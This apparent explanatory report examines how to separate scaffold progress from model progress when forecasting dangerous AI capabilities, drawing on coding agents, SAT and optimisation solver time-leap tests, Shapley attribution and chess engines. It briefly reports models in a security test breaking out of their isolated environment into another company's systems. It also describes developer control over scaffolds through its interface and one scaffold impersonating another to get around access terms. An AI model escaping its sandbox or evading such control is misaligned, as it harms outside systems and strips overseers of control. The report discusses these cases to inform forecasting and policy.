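# Separating scaffold progress from model progress when forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

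## What is a scaffold, and why should a forecast treat it apart from the model?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained neural network, usually a large language model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the agent works. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies tools, memory, prompts and retries. Developers improve both parts, and improving either can raise the agent's score on a test. Considering only one part can therefore cause errors in laws and in forecasts of when AI systems will acquire a dangerous ability.

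### A bug fix, step by step

The division of work between scaffold and model is easiest to see in a small job, such as fixing a bug in a code repository (the files that make up a program). *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scaffold for this. One of its examples involves a 3,093-line Python file that solves Diophantine equations (equations with whole-number solutions).

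The scaffold first combines the bug report, some instructions and the documentation for a short list of commands into one block of text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model only returns text, consisting of a sentence or two of reasoning and one command, such as a search for a function name. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the next prompt. If the search has more than 50 matches, the scaffold leaves them out of the prompt and includes a suggestion to narrow the search instead.

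When the model outputs a command to open the right file, the scaffold displays at most 100 lines of it, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. In the Diophantine example, the model then wrote that the code needed a check that all powers are the same, and gave a command to replace lines 404 to 407. After such a command, the scaffold runs a linter, a program that detects errors in code without executing it. If the edit is valid, the scaffold applies it to the file and includes the updated lines in the next prompt. Otherwise, it discards the edit, shows the model the error message and lets it try again. The scaffold also keeps the prompt short by shrinking all but the five latest results to one line each. When the cost of a run passed $4, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

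So the model provided the diagnosis and the new code, and the scaffold provided everything that let the model find, view and edit the file and recover from mistakes. The scaffold affects the score. With GPT-4 Turbo in both cases, Yang and colleagues' agent solved 18% of 300 such tasks with these special commands and 11% with a plain command line.

The loop has hardly changed since 2024. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each call to the model yields either a final message or a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

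### The parts of a scaffold

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all of them for coding. The scaffolds range in size from mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python, to Codex, which has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the extra code in the big products serves safety, user experience and extensions, so a scaffold's length is a poor guide to how much it adds to a score.

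A scaffold gives the model tools, without which it can only produce text. Mini-SWE-agent has one, the command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43.

Context and memory management determines which text the model receives. Every model has a context window, which limits the text in one call, and a long job exceeds that limit. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Codex also keeps notes from one session to the next.

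Prompts are the standing instructions. Skill documents are written guides to particular kinds of task, which the scaffold can load when needed. Nine of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied accept skills in the same file format, so a guide written for one often works in another.

Retries and selection catch errors. Aider, an open-source scaffold, sends the model back to work up to three times if the linter or the tests report a problem. Hermes, another open-source scaffold, can refuse a final answer when the model has changed code and nothing has checked it since. In best-of-k selection, the scaffold runs the same task k times and keeps the best attempt.

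Some scaffolds also call other models. Google's Gemini CLI sends each request to whichever of several Gemini models suits it. Claude Code can divide a job among sub-agents, which are copies of the loop with their own prompts, and then combine their findings.

Definitions differ on the minimum a harness must have. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a loop, an interface to tools, active context management, and at least one control that works even if the model disobeys, such as a spending limit. Read strictly, this definition excludes mini-SWE-agent, which works well even though it just appends every result to an ever longer prompt. The broader usage, which counts all the software around the model as scaffold, suits forecasting better. "Harness" also has an older sense that causes confusion. An evaluation harness is a program outside the agent that runs it on test tasks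 and marks the results.

### Where the border is unclear

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, is the hardest case to classify. A workable rule, in line with de Macedo's definition, is to count anything that changes the weights as part of the model and everything else as part of the scaffold. Under this rule, fine-tuning belongs to the model because it changes the weights.

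The rule works well for classifying changes but less well for attributing gains. A developer can fine-tune a model inside the scaffold it will later sell, so that the model learns to use those specific tools well. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard of agents, speculate that Anthropic benefits from doing this with its Claude models and Claude Code, though they cannot show this with their data. Planning, checking and error recovery are also moving from the scaffold into the weights as developers train models on agent tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces this trend across the field. If a model does well only in the scaffold it trained in, that gain is an interaction, which is the part of a joint gain that neither the model nor the scaffold produces alone, because each makes the other more useful.

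Computation also blurs the border between scaffold and model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation used when the trained model runs on a task. A scaffold can raise inference compute by taking more steps or making more attempts, but a user can also raise it without changing the scaffold, by setting the model to reason for longer.

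Best-of-k selection shows how easily the two get mixed up. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 20% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The code that launches ten attempts and picks the best one is part of the scaffold, but the tenfold spending goes on inference compute, and another scaffold with the same budget might do as well. The real gain would probably be smaller than the formula gives, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and the scaffold needs a way to recognise the good attempt. A comparison of scaffolds means little unless it states the budget. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test, but Barbaste and colleagues point out that it used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes)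 as an ordinary chat.

Teams of agents raise the question of what "the model" even is. Omnigent, a program from the company Databricks, coordinates coding agents from eleven different vendors. Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair,

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the harness and $\mathcal{M}$ may be one model or a set $\{\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_k\}$. The coordinating code then falls under $\mathcal{H}$. But if the scaffold of a cheap model passes the difficult steps to a stronger one, much of the improvement comes from the stronger model. To measure a scaffold, an evaluator has to keep the whole set of models the same.

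### Dangerous capabilities and how evaluators test for them

In these forecasts, a dangerous capability is the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack or with biological harm, or to automate AI research itself. Automating AI research is included because it could bring the other abilities sooner. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous only when it helps someone overcome a real obstacle on a plausible route to harm.

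Cyberattacks have already met that standard. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evidence on biology is more mixed. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether participants completed the work.

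Evaluators usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One example is SWE-bench, the source of the bug-fixing tasks above, whose Verified version has 500 tasks that human reviewers have checked. Its maintainers publish one ranking that is open to any agent and another in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. In the second ranking, mini-SWE-agent is a reference scaffold, held fixed across models so that changes in score reflect the models. However, version 2 of mini-SWE-agent changed how the model issues commands, and the maintainers warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable.

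The scaffold gap is the difference between a model's score in the best available scaffold and its score in the reference scaffold, at a stated budget. A model that solves 60% of tasks in the best scaffold and 45% in the reference has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Finding the higher number takes elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test through its scaffold, prompts, budget or fine-tuning. Evaluators who do too little of this can miss an ability the model has. They can also tune so closely to the test tasks that the score overstates what the agent would do elsewhere. To avoid the second problem, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and reporting results only on tasks kept aside. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,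 Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

### Different trends, owners and points of control

A firm that wants a better model generally has to train one. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, so few firms can do it.

Scaffolds are cheap by comparison, and outsiders can build them. Yang and colleagues were a university group with no access to the weights of the models they used. The Princeton and Stanford team behind *mini-swe-agent*, a tiny scaffold, reports on its PyPI page that it scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, though with a far stronger model than those of 2024. Scaffolds also spread as code. After the source of Claude Code became public by accident in March 2026, volunteers rewrote its design in two programming languages, and their version drew about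 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days. A scaffold can also change after release. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts and tool settings from its own servers, with no new version for users to install, and it does so when a new model comes out, so both parts of the agent change on the same day.

This affects forecasts because the usual trend lines combine model progress and scaffold progress. One popular trend line tracks the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%), measured by how long they take skilled humans. Better models and better scaffolds both lengthen the time horizon, but only model progress depends on ever larger training runs. If that growth slowed, the trend might slow a little or a lot, depending on how much scaffolds had contributed. Some researchers compare the two using the compute-equivalent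 gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement such as a scaffold. But a single factor may not fit every model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another.

Scaffolds also complicate regulation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer. A new scaffold can make an agent more capable without adding to that amount. It can also shorten an evaluation's validity period, the time for which regulators can rely on the evaluation's conclusion without a new test.

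A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has some control over scaffolds, because every outside scaffold has to call the model through the developer's interface, where the developer can watch for misuse and refuse service. This control is imperfect. For example, Pi, an open-source scaffold, identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that its users can run it on a consumer subscription. If the weights are public, the developer doesn't have this control.

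Gundlach and colleagues argue that how much a stolen or leaked scaffold matters depends on how closely it fits one model. A closely fitted scaffold is of little use without the matching weights, while a general one could improve many models. They also expect scaffolds to become more expensive as firms use computation to optimise them, which would again leave the best ones with a few large developers. Google has already moved in that direction by replacing its open-source Gemini CLI with a closed successor for consumers.

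### Older cases of a core and its software

As with AI agents, people in several older fields have built better and better software around a core that was itself improving.

| Field | Core | Surrounding software | What the division separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Computer | Solver, a program that finds the best choice under constraints | Hardware from software |
| Classical computer chess | Computer | Chess program | Hardware from software |
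| Chess and Go with neural networks | Trained game network | Search, which looks ahead through possible moves | Learned weights from the program that uses them |
| AI agents | Model | Scaffold | Learned weights from the program that uses them |

Researchers in the older fields can run a time leap test, which few people have done with AI agents. They run new software on an old core and old software on a new core, and see which combination does better.

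The first two rows separate hardware from software, which is different from separating model from scaffold. A model is itself software, and it improves through better training methods as well as through more and faster chips. The scaffold also runs on improving hardware. Even if software accounted for half of the progress in solvers, scaffolds would not necessarily account for half of the progress in agents, because most of what counts as software in a solver would be part of the model in an agent. The game networks are a closer comparison, because there too a program written by people calls on fixed, learned weights, although searching through the moves of a board game is a much narrower task than a scaffold's. Solvers and chess programs can offer a method for dividing a gain between two parts that changed together, and some experience of how that method goes wrong.

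## How can solver progress be split between software and hardware?

Solvers are well suited to studying how much software and hardware each contribute to progress, because old versions survive, test problems come in standard file formats, and researchers can score a run by whether it finishes and how long it takes. Between about 2000 and 2020, both the solvers and the computers running them improved greatly. Comparing scores from the start and end of that period measures the combined gain, but doesn't separate the software's contribution from the hardware's.

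### Four scores instead of two

Let $P(c, s)$ be the performance of a system with core $c$ and software $s$, where $c$ and $s$ are each 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The core is the computer that runs a solver, or the model that an AI agent uses.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old core | $P(0,0)$ | $P(0,1)$ |
| New core | $P(1,0)$ | $P(1,1)$ |

Historical results give only $P(0,0)$ and $P(1,1)$, because people usually run current software on current machines. A time leap test measures the other two scores by running old software on new machines and new software on old machines.

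With all four scores, there are two routes from the old system to the new one. Someone who replaces the core first gains

$$C_1 = P(1,0) - P(0,0)$$

from the core, and then

$$S_2 = P(1,1) - P(1,0)$$

from the software. Someone who replaces the software first gains

$$S_1 = P(0,1) - P(0,0)$$

from the software, and then

$$C_2 = P(1,1) - P(0,1)$$

from the core. Both routes add up to the same total, but they can credit the core with very different amounts. The difference is the interaction:

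$$I = C_2 - C_1 = S_2 - S_1 = P(1,1) - P(1,0) - P(0,1) + P(0,0).$$

A positive interaction means each part makes the other more useful. A negative one means the parts partly do the same job, so having one leaves less for the other to add. If the interaction is zero, the order doesn't matter and the split is unambiguous.

### The SAT time leap test

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports results for all four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new hardware on one problem, Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. SAT asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For instance, "x or y, and not both" can be made true by setting x to true and y to false. Engineers translate practical tasks, such as checking a circuit design, into formulas with thousands of variables or more.

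A typical solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows from it, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers also began to record the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, which stops them from repeating the mistake elsewhere in the search. Most leading solvers still work this way, with many refinements.

The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had two Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz, and 128 GB of memory. Fichte and colleagues gave every solver the same 200 formulas, or instances, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per instance, and counted how many it solved.

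| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Moving from Grasp on the old machine to CaDiCaL on the new one raises the number of solved instances from 73 to 190, a gain of 117. If the hardware is counted first, the new machine adds 3 instances (73 to 76) and the new solver adds the other 114. If the software is counted first, the new solver adds 25 (73 to 98) and the new machine adds the other 92. Hardware's share of the gain is therefore either 3% or 79%, depending only on the order of counting. The interaction, which is the part of the gain that requires both changes, is 89 instances, or about three quarters of the total.

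With siege as the old solver, the new machine adds 56 instances if counted first (37 to 93) and again 92 if counted second, so the interaction falls to 36. Fichte and colleagues used both grasp and siege, and either is a reasonable choice for "the old software". But grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, while siege solved two and a half times as many instances.

The choice of new solver also affects the split. MapleSat19 won the 2019 edition of the field's main competition and solved the most instances on the new machine, but it did worse than Glucose and CaDiCaL on the old one. From Grasp to MapleSat19, the new machine alone adds 3 solved instances, the new solver alone adds 4, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 115. Fichte and colleagues could not firmly explain MapleSat19's weakness on the old machine, but suspected that its developers had tuned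 it closely to modern hardware. A model fine-tuned inside one scaffold could produce the same pattern.

Some simple solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth are an even clearer example. One of them, which uses the older search method without learning from contradictions, solved 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, it solved 4 on the old machine but 45 on the new one. Testing each improvement separately would have suggested that neither helped.

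The design of the test also affected these numbers. Fichte and colleagues limited memory to 512 MB on both machines and used only solvers that run on a single processor core, so the counts leave out gains from larger memory and multiple cores, two of the main ways computers improved. They ran the old solvers under modern operating systems, partly because the 1990s systems lack drivers for modern chips, so progress in operating systems isn't counted as either software or hardware progress. The best combinations solved 188 to 195 of the 200 instances, which left little room for improvement. A harder set would probably have shown a larger gain from using new solvers on new hardware, but the old solvers might have solved none of it.

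### Averaging over both orders

Since neither order has a better claim than the other, a natural solution is to average them. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the members of a team:

$$\phi_C = \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_S = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{2}.$$

The two values always add up to the total gain. Crediting each part with what it adds alone and then dividing the interaction equally gives the same values. For the change from Grasp to CaDiCaL, hardware gets $(3 + 92)/2 = 47.5$ instances and software gets $(25 + 114)/2 = 69.5$.

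| Old solver | New solver | Hardware counted first | Hardware counted second | Interaction | Hardware's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | CaDiCaL | 3 | 92 | 89 | 41% |
| siege | CaDiCaL | 56 | 92 | 36 | 48% |
| Grasp | MapleSat19 | 3 | 118 | 115 | 50% |
| siege | MapleSat19 | 56 | 118 | 62 | 55% |
| Best of three | Best of three | 37 | 74 | 37 | 50% |

The last row treats each generation's three solvers as a team and counts an instance as solved if any member solved it. The old team solved 87 instances on the old machine. Changing only the machine or only the team raised the total to 124, and changing both raised it to 198, so the gain splits exactly evenly between hardware and software.

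Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the split still depends on which solvers one compares. Across all nine pairings of the three old and three new solvers, hardware's average share ranges from 37% to 55%. It falls to 26% when the comparison runs from Satz, a solver from 1998, to CaDiCaL. Fichte and colleagues ran Satz but left it out of the main contest because it solved only 7 instances on the old machine and 9 on the new.

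The average has a convenient link to the time leap test. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives

$$\phi_S - \phi_C = P(0,1) - P(1,0),$$

which is the score of new software on the old core minus the score of old software on the new core. So whichever side wins a time leap test also has the larger average contribution, and by the same margin. In the SAT test, the new solvers on the old machine averaged 94 solved instances, and the old solvers on the new machine averaged 80. That is a modest win for software. But the contest between those two cells says nothing about the size of the interaction, which also requires $P(0,0)$ and $P(1,1)$.

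The same method works for more than two parts. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it to divide progress in image recognition among better algorithms, more training compute and more data. The Shapley value averages over all six orders in which these three parts can change. They estimated that algorithms accounted for 44% of the improvement from AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to a much later model called ViT-H/14. For the improvement from ResNeXt-101, a model from the years between, to ViT-H/14, the share was 30%. They predicted the score of each mixed combination from an equation fitted to published results instead of training the combinations, so the accuracy of their split depends on the accuracy of that equation.

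A Shapley value divides credit fairly between software and hardware, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one of them stopped improving. Someone running Grasp on the 2019 machine would have solved 114 more instances by switching to CaDiCaL, whereas the Shapley average is 69.5. Such predictions should use the gain from the available upgrade to the existing system.

The sign of the interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as differences, as they have been so far, or as ratios. The new machine let siege solve 56 more instances (37 to 93) and CaDiCaL 92 more (98 to 190), so the interaction in differences is positive, at 36 instances. In ratios it is negative, because the new machine multiplied siege's count by 2.5 and CaDiCaL's by only 1.9. Whether better software makes better hardware more valuable therefore depends on how value is defined, as additional problems solved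 or as a percentage increase.

Studies of speed nearly always use ratios. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) multiplies the gains from hardware and algorithms to get a combined figure. This method is simple, but the order in which hardware and software are upgraded is irrelevant only if a new machine speeds up old and new software by the same factor. Checking that requires measurements of both old and new software on both old and new machines.

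### Speed-ups in linear and mixed-integer programming

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), the best-known recent study of optimisation software, leaves out one combination of software and hardware. It covers two kinds of problem that businesses solve every day. In a linear program, the goal is to find the quantities that minimise a cost or maximise a profit, when that cost or profit and all the constraints are simple weighted sums. An oil refinery might use one to decide how much of each crude to buy. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes, which usually makes the problem much harder.

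Koch and colleagues estimated that computers became about 20 times faster at solving linear and mixed-integer programs over the two decades. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. Multiplying each algorithm gain by the hardware gain gives total speed-ups of about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer ones.

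To measure the hardware factor, they ran CPLEX 7, a solver from 2000, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer. On 33 linear programs, the modern machine was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to almost 47 times. A second test, on network-flow problems, gave an average speedup of 20, but this fell by half when other work kept the rest of the modern processor busy. To measure the software factor, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine only. The 2020 solvers don't run on the old 32-bit computers.

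Koch and colleagues measured the gain from new hardware first, then the gain from new software. Nobody knows how much the new hardware would add if the software were upgraded first. Erdil and Besiroglu say the study ran new solvers on old hardware, but it did not.

This order of counting tends to favour software. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, while the old ones could use only one, except for one family of methods for linear programs. Part of the factor of 50 therefore comes from extra cores, which are hardware, but the calculation credits it to algorithms because the gain appears only when the new solvers are used. The move to 64-bit computing, which lets a program use far more memory, causes the same problem because the old programs didn't benefit until someone rewrote them.

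### How the comparison's rules change the answer

For each instance, Koch and colleagues took the fastest result from any solver of the period, using up to three products for the years around 2001 and up to five for 2020. They call this the virtual best solver. In an earlier round of tests, three leading commercial solvers had about the same average speed, yet on single instances the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. The virtual best solver therefore measures the whole field and avoids penalising an era for one product's weak spot. It also makes both generations look faster than any single program a customer could buy. Taking the best result from several scaffolds on each task would have the same effect when measuring an AI agent.

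A more serious problem is that the factor of 50 leaves out instances that the old solvers never finished. It covers only the 105 mixed-integer instances that both generations solved within 24 hours. In the newest test collection, MIPLIB 2017, no old solver could finish 149 of the 240 instances within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those instances (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme values).

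What speed-up should these 149 instances count for? The true time of the old solvers is unknown and might be years. A common approach is to pretend that a failed run finished at the time limit, or to multiply the limit by a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried several versions of this rule on the same collection:

| Time limit | No penalty | Limit counted 10 times | Limit counted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
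| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six figures compare the same old and new software, yet the largest is 220 times the smallest. One could reach almost any number by adding more instances that the old solvers can't finish and allowing more time. Koch and colleagues therefore kept the speed-up on instances that both old and new solvers could solve separate from the count of newly solvable ones.

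The choice of instances can also bias the measured speed-up. Problems usually enter a collection because somebody found them difficult, and removing the "too easy" ones raises the speed-up. Developers also tune new solvers on the public collections, which favors those solvers and could lead to an overestimate of progress. On the other hand, users avoid writing problems that current solvers can't handle, so the collections contain few examples of what a future solver might make possible.

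Estimates of algorithmic progress in image recognition depend just as much on the chosen target. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted equation to estimate how quickly algorithms were reducing the training compute needed for a given accuracy. For a target of 60% accuracy, the required compute halved every 7.7 months. For a target of 88%, it halved every 0.7 months, because older methods would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach that accuracy, if they could reach it at all. A gain expressed as equivalent compute therefore needs to be reported with its target.

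Earlier studies of CPLEX had produced widely varying figures. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) tracks its linear programming code from 1988 to 2004 and attributes a 3,300-fold speedup to algorithms and a 1,600-fold speedup to machines, which multiply to more than five million. Like the virtual best solver, the algorithmic figure is based on the fastest of three methods for each problem.

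For mixed-integer problems, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that the solver CPLEX became 29,530 times faster between version 1.2 in 1991 and version 11.0 in 2007 from software changes alone. Bixby reached this total by accumulating the speed-ups from each version to the next over a library of 1,852 problems. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9, according to Koch and colleagues. Time limits probably explain much of the gap. Version 1.2 solved only 15% of 1,852 problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, against 67% for version 11.0 on the same hardware. If a direct comparison records the limit as the time for every unfinished run, it leaves out the extra time the old version would have needed.

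Bixby ended the 2015 talk by asking whether you would rather have a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine or a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine. He answered that the newer solver on the older machine would be about 400 times faster. He seems to have calculated this figure rather than measured it, which requires assuming that the software and hardware speedups multiply. Koch and colleagues couldn't run current solvers on machines from around 2001, let alone 1991. Bixby also had a commercial interest in large software gains, as Hernandez and Brown point out. Still, the estimate could be much too high without changing which combination is faster.

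### From unsolved to solved

For forecasts of dangerous capabilities, when a system can first do something matters more than how quickly it does it. Koch and colleagues describe a common life cycle for mixed-integer problems. At first, no solver can solve the problem. The step from unsolved to solved "is almost always due to algorithmic improvements". Software and hardware then both shorten the solving time until the problem counts as easy. After that, most speed-ups come from hardware alone.

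The way these solvers work explains why. A solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the easier linear program. If the answer calls for 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 and another with at least 4, and repeats the process on each branch. When every branch splits again, each level doubles the work, so a machine that is 20 times faster gets only about four levels deeper in the same time. A better algorithm can remove most of the branches. In one instance that Koch and colleagues ran on both complete systems, the number of branches examined fell from 28,354 to 1, and the time from more than 32 hours to under 3 seconds. In another, which had never needed many branches, the total speedup was a factor of 33.

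Extra time helped the old solvers surprisingly little. Raising the limit from 2 hours to 24 is much like using a machine 12 times as fast, but it let them solve only 14 more instances. The remaining instances would have needed a far larger speedup.

Historical records for SAT contain similar jumps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces solving times in which one instance was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 but took 0.21 seconds in 1996. The hardware used is unclear, and the researcher who collected the times chose examples that illustrate fast progress. But two years of ordinary hardware improvement could account for only a small part of this speedup.

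Linear programs are an exception. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished nearly all of the linear programs that the new ones could. Memory was often the obstacle for the largest problems. When researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables in 2008, suitable methods needed about 256 GB of memory, which few people had. The first successful run, in 2009, took 139 days because the solver had to keep much of its data outside main memory. So hardware can also determine which problems can be solved, particularly when the obstacle is a fixed requirement rather than a rapidly growing search.

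The interaction between software and hardware can also change over time. Recent processors mainly offer more cores for working on many branches at once, but the best recent algorithms for mixed-integer problems reduce the number of branches, which leaves the extra cores with less to do. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms now support each other less than they used to. A split measured in one decade may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even in the same field.

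### How typical are these fields?

SAT and linear programming have large research communities, valuable commercial uses and decades of public benchmarks. In 2010, a council of advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the evidence for this claim came from linear solvers alone.

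They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, where a family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it reduced the number of steps needed in the worst case as the problem grows. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a method whose work grew exponentially was replaced by one whose work grew far more slowly.

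Software outpaced hardware more often on larger problems. The share of families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% for inputs with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. A better algorithm typically saves a larger fraction of the work on larger inputs. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, better algorithms produced a total gain of about 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4-million-fold for a hundred million.

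One explanation for positive interactions between software and hardware is that faster machines with more memory let people attempt larger problems, where the newer algorithms have a greater advantage. Testing the new software only on the old machine, with inputs small enough to fit, would miss most of that advantage.

Sherry and Thompson's survey can't show how representative practical solvers are, because it covers worst-case guarantees and methods that always find an exact answer. Much of the progress in solvers comes from techniques that work well on typical instances without improving any guarantee. Koch and colleagues note that theoretical progress in linear programming was limited during the twenty years in which the solvers became nine times faster. Some of the algorithm families that appear stagnant in the survey may therefore have improved in practice.

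Some progress may also have gone uncounted because it came from approximation, where an algorithm accepts a small error in return for speed. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Thompson also co-wrote, examined 118 problems and found that only about 20% had benefited substantially from approximation. It also cites research finding that for around half of the problems studied, the best known algorithm already matches the theoretical limit on how slowly the work can grow with problem size. Some of the stagnation therefore occurred because people had already solved the problems as well as possible, not because they had neglected them. No comparable limit is known for scaffolds, so this part of the record is weak evidence that they will stall.

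Grace's study instead looked at measured performance in six areas: SAT, the games of chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes the optimisation problems above) and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would give software between a third and a half of the total. The evidence for this range is uneven. It was unclear how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware, and Grace described the estimates of hardware's contribution to chess as very noisy.

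In several of these areas, Grace estimated software's contribution by subtracting the progress expected from hardware from the total. This is the two-by-two design with the mixed cells replaced by an estimate. The whole interaction is credited to software if that estimate comes from running an old program on faster machines, and to hardware if it comes from running a recent program on slower machines. Two researchers could therefore follow the same procedure with equally good data and still report different shares.

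Grace's SAT figures avoid this problem because the main competition ran its 2007 and 2009 rounds on identical machines. Between those rounds, the best solving times for the practical and hand-made instances used in both fell by about 13% a year. Across the three rounds from 2007 to 2011, instances that initially took less than a second improved by about 9% a year, while those that took more than 100 seconds improved by about 24%. Hardware changed slightly for the 2011 round, but not by enough to explain a gap between easy and hard instances within the same contest.

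Grace also warns that studies like this one probably overestimate typical progress. Researchers tend to write about problems that are improving quickly, and a field with a good benchmark may improve faster because people aim at it. Grace therefore gives more weight to competitions planned in advance than to examples chosen afterwards. Tests of AI agents share the second problem, because developers of both models and scaffolds try to raise scores on a few public benchmarks. A large software share on such a benchmark would be weaker evidence about tasks nobody has optimised for, which include many of the tasks that matter for dangerous capabilities.

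## What do chess and Go engines show about better software on an old core?

A chess program can always be tested against a stronger opponent, so its rating has no fixed ceiling, whereas the SAT solvers' scores were capped by the 200 formulas in their test. Testers can also run the same program at almost any speed, so they can imitate a computer from 1995. Some newer engines use a trained neural network that can play with or without the search program around it, much as a model can run with or without a scaffold.

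### Ratings and imitation old computers

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) divides a chess engine's work into looking ahead through possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions. The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of moves. If the player to move always has ten options, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million.

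Elo ratings, which take their name from their inventor, Arpad Elo, measure playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts results. On the usual formula, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. An average club player has a rating of around 1500, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), and players at national level are above 2000. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, was at about 2850. *PAWN* (2026) puts the first version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692. By the formula, the first version would score less than half a point in a hundred games against its descendant.

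A rating only has meaning within the group of players whose games produced it. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out, 1800 on a list of engines is a different level from 1800 among human tournament players. So if an engine has never played humans under tournament conditions, saying that it plays "at Kasparov's level" is partly a guess.

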